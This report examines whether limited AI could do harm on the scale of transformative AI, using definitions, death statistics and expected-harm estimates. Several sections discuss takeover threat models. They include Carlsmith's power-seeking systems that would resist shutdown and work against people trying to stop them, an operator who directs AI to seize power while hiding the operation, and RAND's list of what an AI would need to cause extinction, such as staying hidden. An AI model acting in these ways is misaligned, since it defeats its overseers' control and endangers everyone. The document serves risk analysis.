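# Can limited AI do as much harm as transformative AI?

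## What counts as limited AI and what counts as transformative AI

Limited AI is any AI system that falls short of transformative AI because its scope, autonomy or ability is restricted. Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers disagree about whether limited AI could do harm on the scale that many of them fear from transformative AI. Some think it could, and that it might do more harm than all other technologies combined, because a weapon or surveillance network can ruin many lives without broad intelligence or independence. Others think its effects are limited because power, including military power, comes from human institutions that AI assists but does not replace. A third group accepts that limited AI can do serious damage but thinks the worst outcomes, such as a permanent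 loss of human control, require systems that are both general and autonomous.

How far these people really disagree depends on what they mean by their terms, and usage is loose.

### Narrow, general and autonomous systems

A narrow AI system does one task or a small class of tasks. AlphaGo, for example, which the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, plays it better than the best humans but can do nothing else. General-purpose AI performs many kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples language models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, image generators, and systems that control robots.

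The line between narrow and general AI is blurry. Bengio and colleagues also count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt models of this kind to other work, such as finding where a small molecule will bind or designing new peptides. This will seem odd to anyone who thinks of protein prediction as the textbook case of narrow AI. Chatbots are also hard to classify. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) reports that some researchers see ChatGPT as an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can), while many others still call it narrow because it does only one task, text-based chat. The second view is hard to sustain, since a user can ask for a contract, a translation, a proof or a computer program through chat. People who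 call a chatbot narrow probably mean that it is limited, which is a different claim.

A system can be general and still limited. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because, in early 2026, those systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. A plain chatbot is further limited because it answers and then waits for the next message.

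That restriction is on autonomy, a system's ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human direction. A coding agent such as Claude Code has a good deal of autonomy, since the user states a goal and the agent writes, runs and corrects the program. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), agents differ from earlier generative models because they can act, directly affecting their environment and the systems they connect to.

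Autonomy does not require generality. AlphaGo chooses every move of a game without help. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts it as a real planner because it uses a model of its world to select actions in pursuit of an objective, but that world is only the game of Go. A chatbot is broad and passive, AlphaGo is narrow and autonomous, and a coding agent is fairly broad and fairly autonomous. A system is "narrow" if its scope is restricted, and "limited" if it is restricted on any of these dimensions, including skill.

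### Defining transformative AI by its effects

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as a rough sketch. Because the sketch leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

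- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as a sufficiently advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon might be.

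The bar for transformative AI is very high. Muehlhauser complains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition take it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business reports.

The definition doesn't specify how versatile the AI must be, because transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than by its level of ability, as AGI and superintelligence are. A system that is superb in a few domains and useless elsewhere can therefore qualify, provided the domains matter enough. Karnofsky gave the examples of AI that speeds up one highly important area of science while remaining weak in others, and AI that reduces the labour of interpreting data so much that surveillance advances dramatically, though he said that whether the surveillance case would count depends on how it played out. He wanted the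 definition to allow for such systems because they might bring different risks and benefits from a superintelligence and still deserve attention, and because forecasts go wrong if they assume that AI must first copy most of what a human brain does.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) compares definitions of transformative AI, including one by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who applies the term to anything that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. His definition includes an ordinary chatbot but excludes a swarm of single-purpose drones, even if the drones started a war. Karnofsky's definition might do the reverse.

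### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think the word "transformative" covers too much, and they divide it into levels. All the levels involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with whatever will, knowledge and resources it has. Change can become irreversible because people grow dependent on a technology. Removing electricity today would probably cause catastrophic loss of life, since hospitals and trade could not run without it. Change can also become irreversible because a technology permanently alters incentives, as nuclear weapons altered the calculations behind any war between great powers. A closely related idea is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse. Even something as mundane as the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 patent, can be locked in. Many people now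 think its layout is poor, but it is very unlikely to change.

The levels differ in how much of life the change reaches (breadth) and how large it is (extremity).

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, automated decision-making |
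| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being, or trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks |

The labels can be confusing because the top level in this scheme is roughly what Karnofsky calls simply "transformative". From here on, this report uses "transformative" on its own in Karnofsky's sense.

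The bottom row matters most for the dispute over limited AI. Economists reserve the term general-purpose technology for something that comes into wide use, finds many applications and leads to developments in other fields, as steam power and computers did. Nuclear weapons meet none of these criteria but still transformed warfare and international relations, so a technology does not need breadth to change an important part of the world permanently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that AI could have a similar effect without further technical advances, through wider use of what existed when they wrote. They concede that whether surveillance ends up entrenching authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology, which fits the view that institutions set the bounds.

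The nuclear comparison also shows a gap in the scheme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assume, for convenience, that breadth and extremity rise together, so that a narrow change is also a comparatively mild one. A nuclear war would be the obvious exception, because its cause would lie in one domain and its consequences would reach all of them. They partly acknowledge this later, when they grant that autonomous weapons could have far wider effects than the scheme suggests if they led to an unprecedented war between great powers. People who worry about limited AI have in mind this combination of a restricted technology and extreme effects. Transformative change is also not necessarily harmful, since electricity changed life irreversibly and mostly for the better.

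### Sizes and sources of harm

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills or harms people on a worldwide scale but from which humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed half a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. People who argue about AI often confuse the two. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) observes that people conventionally picture an existential catastrophe from AI as a decisive event caused by a highly advanced system. Someone who pictures it that way can consistently agree that limited AI might help to kill millions and still say that it poses no existential risk.

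Harms also differ in how they arise. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) add structural harm to the usual categories of misuse and accident. Misuse occurs when a person uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident occurs when the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. Structural harm occurs when a technology changes people's circumstances so that even those who are competent and well-meaning come under pressure to make dangerous choices.

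Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural harm with the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to start and widen the war. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's AI example comes from nuclear strategy. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might lose that confidence and escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The fighting that followed might not involve AI. An AI system would only have to collect and sort data to have this effect, which is why structural harm is so important to the case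 for worrying about limited systems.

Misuse, accident and structural harm overlap in practice, so the terms are more useful for asking about a harm than for classifying it. When an Uber test car killed a person in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the death a purely technical accident. Given what investigators found, it was surely both an accident and a structural harm. It also involved negligence, which fits neither misuse nor accident neatly, as commenters on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse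 AI x-risk dichotomy* point out. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also acknowledges that structural risk overlaps with the other two categories, and that its boundaries are vague if it means only risks in which structural causes are especially important.

### The problem of circularity

If transformative AI is defined by its effects, the claim that limited AI can't do as much harm becomes true by definition. Suppose swarms of cheap autonomous drones, which can only find a target and strike it, set off a war that destroys the present order of states. Under the last of Karnofsky's descriptions, the drones could count as transformative AI. Anyone who had said that limited AI could never do such damage would then be right, but only because the drones would no longer be classed as limited.

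Carlsmith met the same difficulty when he estimated the risk from power-seeking AI. He was trying to forecast transformation on this scale, so he could not also use it to identify the systems that might cause it: "it's the result, not the cause". He defined the systems by their properties instead. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly avoid the problem by referring to AI with the potential for a given level of change, but the disagreement is about how much potential a narrow system has. The effects test would also wrongly exclude a machine that surpassed every human at every task but transformed nothing because its makers kept it locked in a laboratory.

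We can avoid this problem by classifying systems by what they can do and measuring the harm separately. From here on, a system is limited if it can neither do all the work of human scientists unaided nor perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that make up most paid work. These abilities are Karnofsky's first two descriptions without the historical outcome. Transformative AI must still bring about a transition of the right size, but it must also have at least one of these abilities. The drones are therefore limited both before and after the war. A surveillance network that makes a dictatorship permanent is both limited and narrowly transformative.

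The line between limited and transformative AI is not sharp. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, set the threshold at AI that replaces humans in half or more of economically useful work, and noted that specialists had not agreed on a definition. They also let narrow systems meet the threshold collectively, so it is unclear whether a thousand narrow programs that do so are a thousand limited systems or one transformative system. Carlsmith's answer, which seems sensible, is that many smaller systems that interact can count as one system, judged by what they can do together.

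Any such threshold may also be a poor guide to danger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) advises against starting from superintelligence and proposes looking for the smallest sets of abilities that could threaten humanity's survival. Its candidates are technological autonomy, fast replication and social skill. Carlsmith has yet to hear of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for risk, and doubts that one exists. If he is right, some systems classed as limited may be very dangerous, and whether any are is an empirical question.

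## How to compare AI's harms with those of other technologies

The boldest claim about limited AI is that narrow systems could do more harm than all other technologies combined. The closest published statements are about existential risk or transformative AI. ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat* describes a growing belief that AI is a greater existential threat to humanity than asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war combined, but asteroids aren't a technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares tools by how many people one person could harm with them: perhaps 5 with a rock, 100 with a bomb a few centuries ago, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. A nuclear winter today might harm almost 5 billion. It argues that if transformative AI overshadows every earlier tool, one person who misused it could harm everybody. That conclusion depends entirely on the assumption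 that transformative AI would be so powerful, and it doesn't cover limited AI. The 1945 figure also attributes to one person harm that required a government to build the bomb and an air force to drop it.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that the first risks to whole societies will come from limited systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else, but it doesn't compare these risks with those of cars or nuclear weapons.

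"Harm" in the bolder claim could mean the harm AI has already done, the harm we should expect from it, or the worst it could do. The word "could" suggests the worst case, but the claim then fails, at least if we measure harm in deaths. An engineered pathogen might conceivably kill everyone without help from AI, so AI could at most match it. We also can't tell which of two technologies is more likely to end humanity just from knowing that both could. Past and expected harm can at least be compared using numbers.

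### The harm that technologies already do

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). Tobacco and air pollution each kill several million people a year, by the usual estimates. In most recent years, war has directly killed far fewer, roughly 100,000 to 200,000 a year.

Not all of these deaths are harms of a technology. Road deaths are the clearest case, since car crashes require cars. Tobacco is less clear because people smoked it long before there were factories, though the cheap machine-made cigarette is an industrial product. Polluted air comes from engines and power stations, but also from cooking fires, wildfires and dust. War is the most doubtful case, because better weapons evidently don't determine how many people die. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, estimates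 that Genghis Khan's conquests, fought with horses and bows, killed about 9.5% of the world's population, and the Second World War about 2.9%.

Depending on these choices, existing technology kills very roughly ten million people a year. AI has so far killed a small fraction of that number, even if it is blamed for every death in an air strike on a target that software helped to select. Death counts leave out other harms. Time reports that the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI systems in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. But other technologies also ruin lives without ending them, and road crashes injure many more people than they kill. So "more than all other technologies combined" is false as a claim about the past.

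### How much of the harm is AI's

Future harm is harder to assess, partly because AI will usually be only one of several causes. The World Economic Forum (2016) described a machine made from a gun, a quadcopter drone, a camera and face-recognition software, which could fly over a crowd and shoot chosen people on sight. It would need only narrow AI, but the killings would also depend on the gun and the drone, so it isn't obvious why every death should be attributed to the software. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* allows for such shared causes when it says that AI could cause "or be implicated in" the deaths of millions, for example if a state built it into its nuclear strike systems.

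Researchers differ on whether to count harm from weapons that AI helps people develop as harm from AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* sets such weapons aside. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes them, and one of its categories covers the use of AI to enhance existing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI with "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5% on average for 2025–2030. The "dangerous capabilities" category covers malicious people, misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and malfunctions, so the figure does not measure the risk from AI acting without human help.

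Suppose an attack with a pathogen that AI helped design kills a million people. If we attribute all the deaths to AI and also to gene synthesis, we count each death twice, and a comparison between AI and other technologies would include the same victims on both sides. The usual remedy is a counterfactual test, which defines AI's harm as the harm that happens with AI minus the harm that would have happened without it. If the attackers could have killed 400,000 people with older tools, AI's contribution is 600,000 deaths. We attribute the other 400,000 to the older tools, which avoids the double counting.

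The test causes a problem when we compare AI with all other technologies "combined". AI runs on chips and electricity, so taking away all other technologies would also remove AI's harms, and the test would attribute those harms to the other technologies. The claim makes sense only if we subtract AI alone. It then means that AI would add more harm than technology would do in a world without AI, more than doubling the total.

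Specialists call the difference that AI makes to a risk "marginal risk". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using it for hazards that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, and says it should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline, the level of risk without AI, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. Scenarios in which AI escapes human control have no such baseline, as the paper acknowledges, so all of the harm in them would be attributable to AI.

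A baseline can also change over time. If each company compares its new model with the models already on sale, every release may seem to add very little risk while the total risk keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A company could also excuse its recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from competitors. The right baseline for comparing AI with other technologies is a world without AI, although that world gets harder to imagine every year.

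The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study that applied the test by asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. AI's contribution would be the difference, 1.2 percentage points. Language models are general-purpose, so these estimates are evidence about limited AI but hardly about narrow AI.

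Subtracting the risk without AI from the risk with it gives AI's total contribution, even where there is no other way to divide the blame. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that AI may affect all three at once. If AI doubled each of them, for example, the risk would be eight times as large. An analyst who measured only the threat from attackers would see it double and miss most of the increase in risk.

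### Gross harm and net harm

All of these figures are for gross harm, whereas net harm subtracts the benefits. Cars kill over a million people a year, but they also carry patients to hospital and food to towns. The same knowledge can often be used for both harm and benefit. As Muehlhauser points out, a society that can mass-produce chemical and biological weapons can probably also mass-produce fertiliser and penicillin, or soon will be able to.

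The claim has to be about gross harm, because a claim about net harm would be far too easy to satisfy. Average life expectancy worldwide was probably never above 30 before the industrial revolution and had reached about 66 by 2000. Technology doesn't account for all of that increase, but it has surely done more good than harm overall, so its combined net harm is less than zero. Any technology that does even slightly more harm than good, such as the cigarette, would then do more net harm than all the others combined.

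The decision whether to build a technology should still depend on its net harm. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger that it will let someone engineer a pandemic. A similar calculation for AI would have to include the medicines it helps to discover as well as the pathogens. Someone could therefore accept that AI will do enormous gross harm and still favour building it, though no benefit could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed them all.

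### Expected harm and the extreme cases

Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all outcomes. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm over a fixed period.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does the calculation for lone attackers. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. (The report's summary page gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths.) Either toll would be terrible, but it would be about 1% of the number of people killed on the roads each year worldwide.

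Including extreme outcomes changes the comparison completely. The first two rows of this table are invented. The next two show expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, based on estimates of the yearly risk that an engineered pathogen will wipe out humanity, taken from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Those estimates cover engineered pathogens whether or not AI is involved.

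| Case | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented catastrophe | 0.5% | 100 million | 500,000 |
| Invented extinction | 0.5% | 8 billion | 40 million |
| Extinction by engineered pathogen, based on superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 0.0002% | 8 billion | 16,000 |
| Extinction by engineered pathogen, based on domain experts | 0.0228% | 8 billion | 1.8 million |
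| Road traffic in 2025, for comparison | – | – | 1.16 million (actual) |

The hypothetical catastrophe would kill about twice as many people as the Second World War, but because it has only a 0.5% chance of happening each year, its expected annual death toll is less than half that of road traffic. The hypothetical extinction is no more likely, but its expected toll exceeds that of all existing technologies combined. If only one in eighty of these events killed everyone and the rest killed 100 million people each, the extinctions would still account for about half of all expected deaths.

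Existing technology kills roughly ten million people a year, so to do more harm, AI would have to add more than ten million expected deaths a year. If they all came from extinction, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be more than 0.125%, or one in 800. We can't tell from experience whether it is that high. Ten years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising even if the true yearly chance were 20%, and eighty such years would not rule out 3%. The record can never include an extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

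The remaining option is to rely on judgment, and judgments differ enormously. The superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens is far below the one for road traffic, but the domain experts' figure is about a hundred times higher, which puts it above road traffic. Estimates for AI vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of "doom" at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Many of them also think the danger grows with the arrival of AGI, so their estimates can't simply be applied to narrow systems.

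If AI's downsides resemble those of earlier technologies, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues, records like the WHO's deserve more weight. The rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, even though the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. AI's toll might also fall as people learn to manage it. But road traffic has no extreme cases. Regulators and engineers can learn from a million separate crashes, while a single catastrophe might leave them no chance to learn. The claim that narrow AI could do more expected harm than all other technologies is therefore not absurd, but it is unsupported, because it depends on a few very bad scenarios for which there is almost no direct evidence.

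### How much harm would match transformative AI

Even if AI's yearly toll exceeded that of other technologies, its effect would still fall well short of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, the standard that defines transformative AI. To show the size of that transition, Muehlhauser charted six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. He uses war-making capacity to represent technological power in general, rather than well-being, because the historical data on it are unusually good.

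All six lines are nearly flat until shortly after 1800 and then rise sharply (for poverty, he plots the share of people who have escaped it). Average life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before industrialization, and it rose by about 36 years afterwards. By comparison, curing every cancer would add about 2.8 years to life expectancy in the United States. World GDP per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between 90 and 200 until 1800 and reached 6,539 by 2000. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly argue that neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine seems to have changed these measures as much on its own.

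The Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population by Muehlhauser's estimate, and the First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed about 4.1%. Neither these disasters nor the Second World War changed the long-run trends lastingly. He found no negative change in recorded history comparable to the industrial revolution.

Muehlhauser could not find long-run data on happiness or social life, and his figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. He also thinks it quite plausible that industry was not the main cause of the change after 1800. These caveats do not make the change much smaller.

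Muehlhauser sets the threshold for reversing that progress at the death of 15% of humanity, or about 1.1 billion people when he wrote. With no precedent to go on, he multiplied the 4.1% lost to the First World War and influenza by four and rounded the result, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. He thinks medieval losses of nearly 10% may be a poor guide because a fast-growing modern economy might be easier to derail than a stagnant one. But even if the true threshold is several times lower, the hypothetical catastrophe that kills 100 million people, just over 1% of humanity, would not reach it. He allows that some changes, such as the emergence of authoritarian rule over the whole world, could have as large an effect with far fewer deaths.

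## The case that limited AI can do harm on a transformative scale

To match transformative AI, a limited system would have to contribute to something like the death of 15% of humanity, Muehlhauser's threshold, or to a lasting political change that was just as bad. The case that this could happen has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some single abilities are enough for enormous harm if somebody puts them to that use.
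2. Where a system lacks goals or the ability to plan, people can supply them.
3. Systems with such abilities may arrive before systems that are general or autonomous.
4. So a catastrophe need not wait for transformative AI.

The first two premises support the claim that limited AI could do this much harm. The third concerns timing, and someone could reject it and still accept that limited AI is very dangerous.

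### One ability may be enough

Transformer gives the example of an expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon. He needs a model that is very good at biology, but not one that can also write a sonnet or run a company. Transformer makes the same point about large cyberattacks and about a non-expert who wants help with a dirty bomb, and adds that a toddler with a gun can be deadly. That comparison slightly overstates the case, because a gun supplies all the destructive power itself, whereas an AI model supplies information or designs that someone still has to turn into a weapon.

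Specialists treat some narrow systems as dangerous. The think tank RAND has published an index of how much various AI tools for biology could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that general-purpose models already add to the danger. They doubt that the need for hands-on laboratory knowledge is as great an obstacle as safety assessments assume.

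*The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026) lists chess, Go, StarCraft and weather forecasting as fields in which AI had beaten the best humans by February 2026. But skill at chess can't be used to cause mass harm, so the first premise depends on AI becoming as good in a field where skill can be used that way.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith looks for three properties to identify which AI systems could take power from humanity against its will.

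The first is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. It has to automate these tasks more or less fully, so a program that only helps a human strategist would not qualify.

The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Some self-driving cars probably do this. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it chooses its output to promote an objective it has.

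The third property is strategic awareness, which requires a model of the world broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A system with this property could predict what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off about as well as a person could, and it would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo lacks this property because it plans only within Go.

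Carlsmith worries about the combination because power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands power has a reason to seek it. A system with all three properties might actively work against the people trying to stop it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

An AI system could meet all three of these conditions and still be limited in the sense used here. Carlsmith deliberately avoids requiring AGI, so a system could qualify if it was superhuman at hacking and political strategy but useless at chemistry. He also admits that some systems that meet his threshold for advanced capability might not be very threatening. He applies the conditions only to catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and he says AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways.

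### People can supply the planning

Carlsmith's second and third conditions require the AI system to plan and to understand power, but humans can already do both. If an ambitious person supplies these abilities, the system needs only advanced capability.

A modified version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows how this might work. In the original, a highly capable AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that people are made of useful matter and might also switch it off, so it destroys or disempowers humanity. In the modified version, the AI is superb at optimising production but has no strategic sense and would never try to seize power. Its operator plans to seize power himself. He breaks his plan into steps the AI can carry out, makes the judgment calls at critical moments, hides the operation from outsiders and deploys more copies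 as his power grows. In the end, everyone except the operator permanently loses control of the future, which is as bad for them as if the AI had planned it.

A more realistic operator would be a state intelligence agency with a system that is very good at hacking and manipulating people. Its officers could direct the system to infiltrate foreign governments and make them dependent on services that only the agency can provide, while the officers decide when to act and when to stay hidden. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, shows that this division of labour is possible. It had no strategic awareness, and people supplied the objective, the intelligence and years of preparation. But Stuxnet damaged only one programme, and even that took an enormous human effort.

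The paperclip story is a thought experiment, so it can't show how likely such a scheme is to succeed. It also separates abilities that may be hard to separate in practice. Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks includes political strategy, and a system that outperformed every human at that would surely have to understand power. The division between clever tool and scheming operator is more plausible for abilities such as designing molecules or finding flaws in software.

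Someone might object that the operator and the system together satisfy all three conditions, so Carlsmith's analysis still holds for the pair. The usual reply is that human direction makes a practical difference. Police, access controls and treaties can restrain people, whereas restraining a misaligned system is an unsolved technical problem. People who run a large operation also send messages, move money and recruit accomplices, all of which investigators can notice. And one person can attend to only so much, a limit that autonomous systems don't have. These differences show that the two cases are distinct, but each of them makes the human-directed case less dangerous.

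The limit on the operator's attention is the most serious. Suppose each copy of a system needs a strategic decision from its operator every half hour, and each decision takes three minutes. One operator can then direct ten copies, and a thousand copies need a hundred operators, any of whom might make a mistake or talk to the police. The operator could let the systems make more of the decisions, but then they would need the planning ability that limited AI is assumed to lack. A government could hire the hundred operators, but it would be relying on an institution as well as on AI.

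The limit does not rule out some harms, because they need few decisions once they have begun. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses as harmful things that replicate without any intelligence. A person who released a contagious pathogen would not have to direct each infection. It is therefore much more plausible that people directing limited AI could cause a pandemic than that they could rule the world, which takes constant management.

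This is largely an old worry about powerful technology in the wrong hands. But unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI model can be copied at almost no cost by anyone who has it, and a single general-purpose model might help with hacking, propaganda and biology. Both differences are reasons to expect misuse to spread more easily, though only the first applies to narrow systems.

### Whether humanity could recover

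Even a terrible harm might leave survivors who could rebuild. In the modified paperclip story, they cannot, because the operator rules permanently. Permanent rule would be an existential catastrophe, and an operator with no rivals left might also decide to kill everyone else. But it is disputed whether anyone could hold such power permanently, since human operators grow old and quarrel with their accomplices.

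Carlsmith has a more general reason for expecting recovery. An AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it, so he finds it much harder to see why they would fail to contain the problem before it reached an existential scale. His argument is about unintended behaviour, and it is less reassuring about misuse, because the operator will resist even if the system doesn't.

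Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes an attempt to work out what it would take to kill everybody. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to refute it using three threats:

- Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter.
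- A combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, and that is less than the mass of plastic produced each year.

The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and stay hidden, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Malicious people could supply the objective and help with the next two. They could hardly supply the fourth, because they would have to survive the collapse of society and keep hunting the other survivors. The second premise is therefore weakest for extinction.

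Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control of the world would need neither speed nor advanced technology, since past genocides show how easily those in control can kill a population. That may be true, but it assumes AI has already taken control, so it gives little support to the claim that limited systems could do such harm.

But harm on a transformative scale doesn't require extinction. By Vermeer's figures, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Its death toll would still be more than six times Muehlhauser's threshold. Someone can accept Vermeer's claims about extinction and still believe that limited AI could help cause a disaster of this size.

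### Which systems come first

The usual argument for the third premise is that AI progress is uneven, so a dangerous skill could appear in a system that is mediocre at everything else. Carlsmith offered some support for this in 2021, when he wrote that translation and protein classification didn't seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness, and that other powerful tasks might not either. Specialised systems might need less of both, and developers might avoid building systems that plan because of the risk.

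He also gave reasons to expect the opposite, mainly that planning is useful for many tasks people want done. The coding agents now on sale suggest that this has mattered more than the reasons on the other side. A long period with highly capable tools that can't act on their own is no longer plausible.

But the conclusion doesn't depend on such a period. An agent can be quite autonomous and still fall far short of doing all the work of human scientists or most paid work. The conclusion requires only that a dangerous ability arrive before AI reaches that level, whether or not the system with that ability can plan. This makes the third premise easier to defend, but we can then infer much less from it about systems without autonomy.

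### AI as a source of other dangerous technologies

A limited system might do most of its harm indirectly, by helping people develop or obtain other dangerous technologies. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024) sets out the argument that some non-AI technologies, such as engineered plagues or molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), would threaten humanity if anyone developed them. On this argument, AI poses an existential risk because it will markedly speed up their development and widen access to them.

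The argument has several versions. The simplest is that humanity will meet the dangers sooner, presumably with less time to prepare. Another is that AI might give small groups extreme destructive power without giving anyone else a defence. A third is that a handful of people could carry out a genocide if AI did the work. Large projects have always needed many workers, and that need has been a safeguard because most people won't help with genocide and some will try to stop it. The last is that powerful technologies also raise the chance of a catastrophic accident, even when nobody intends harm.

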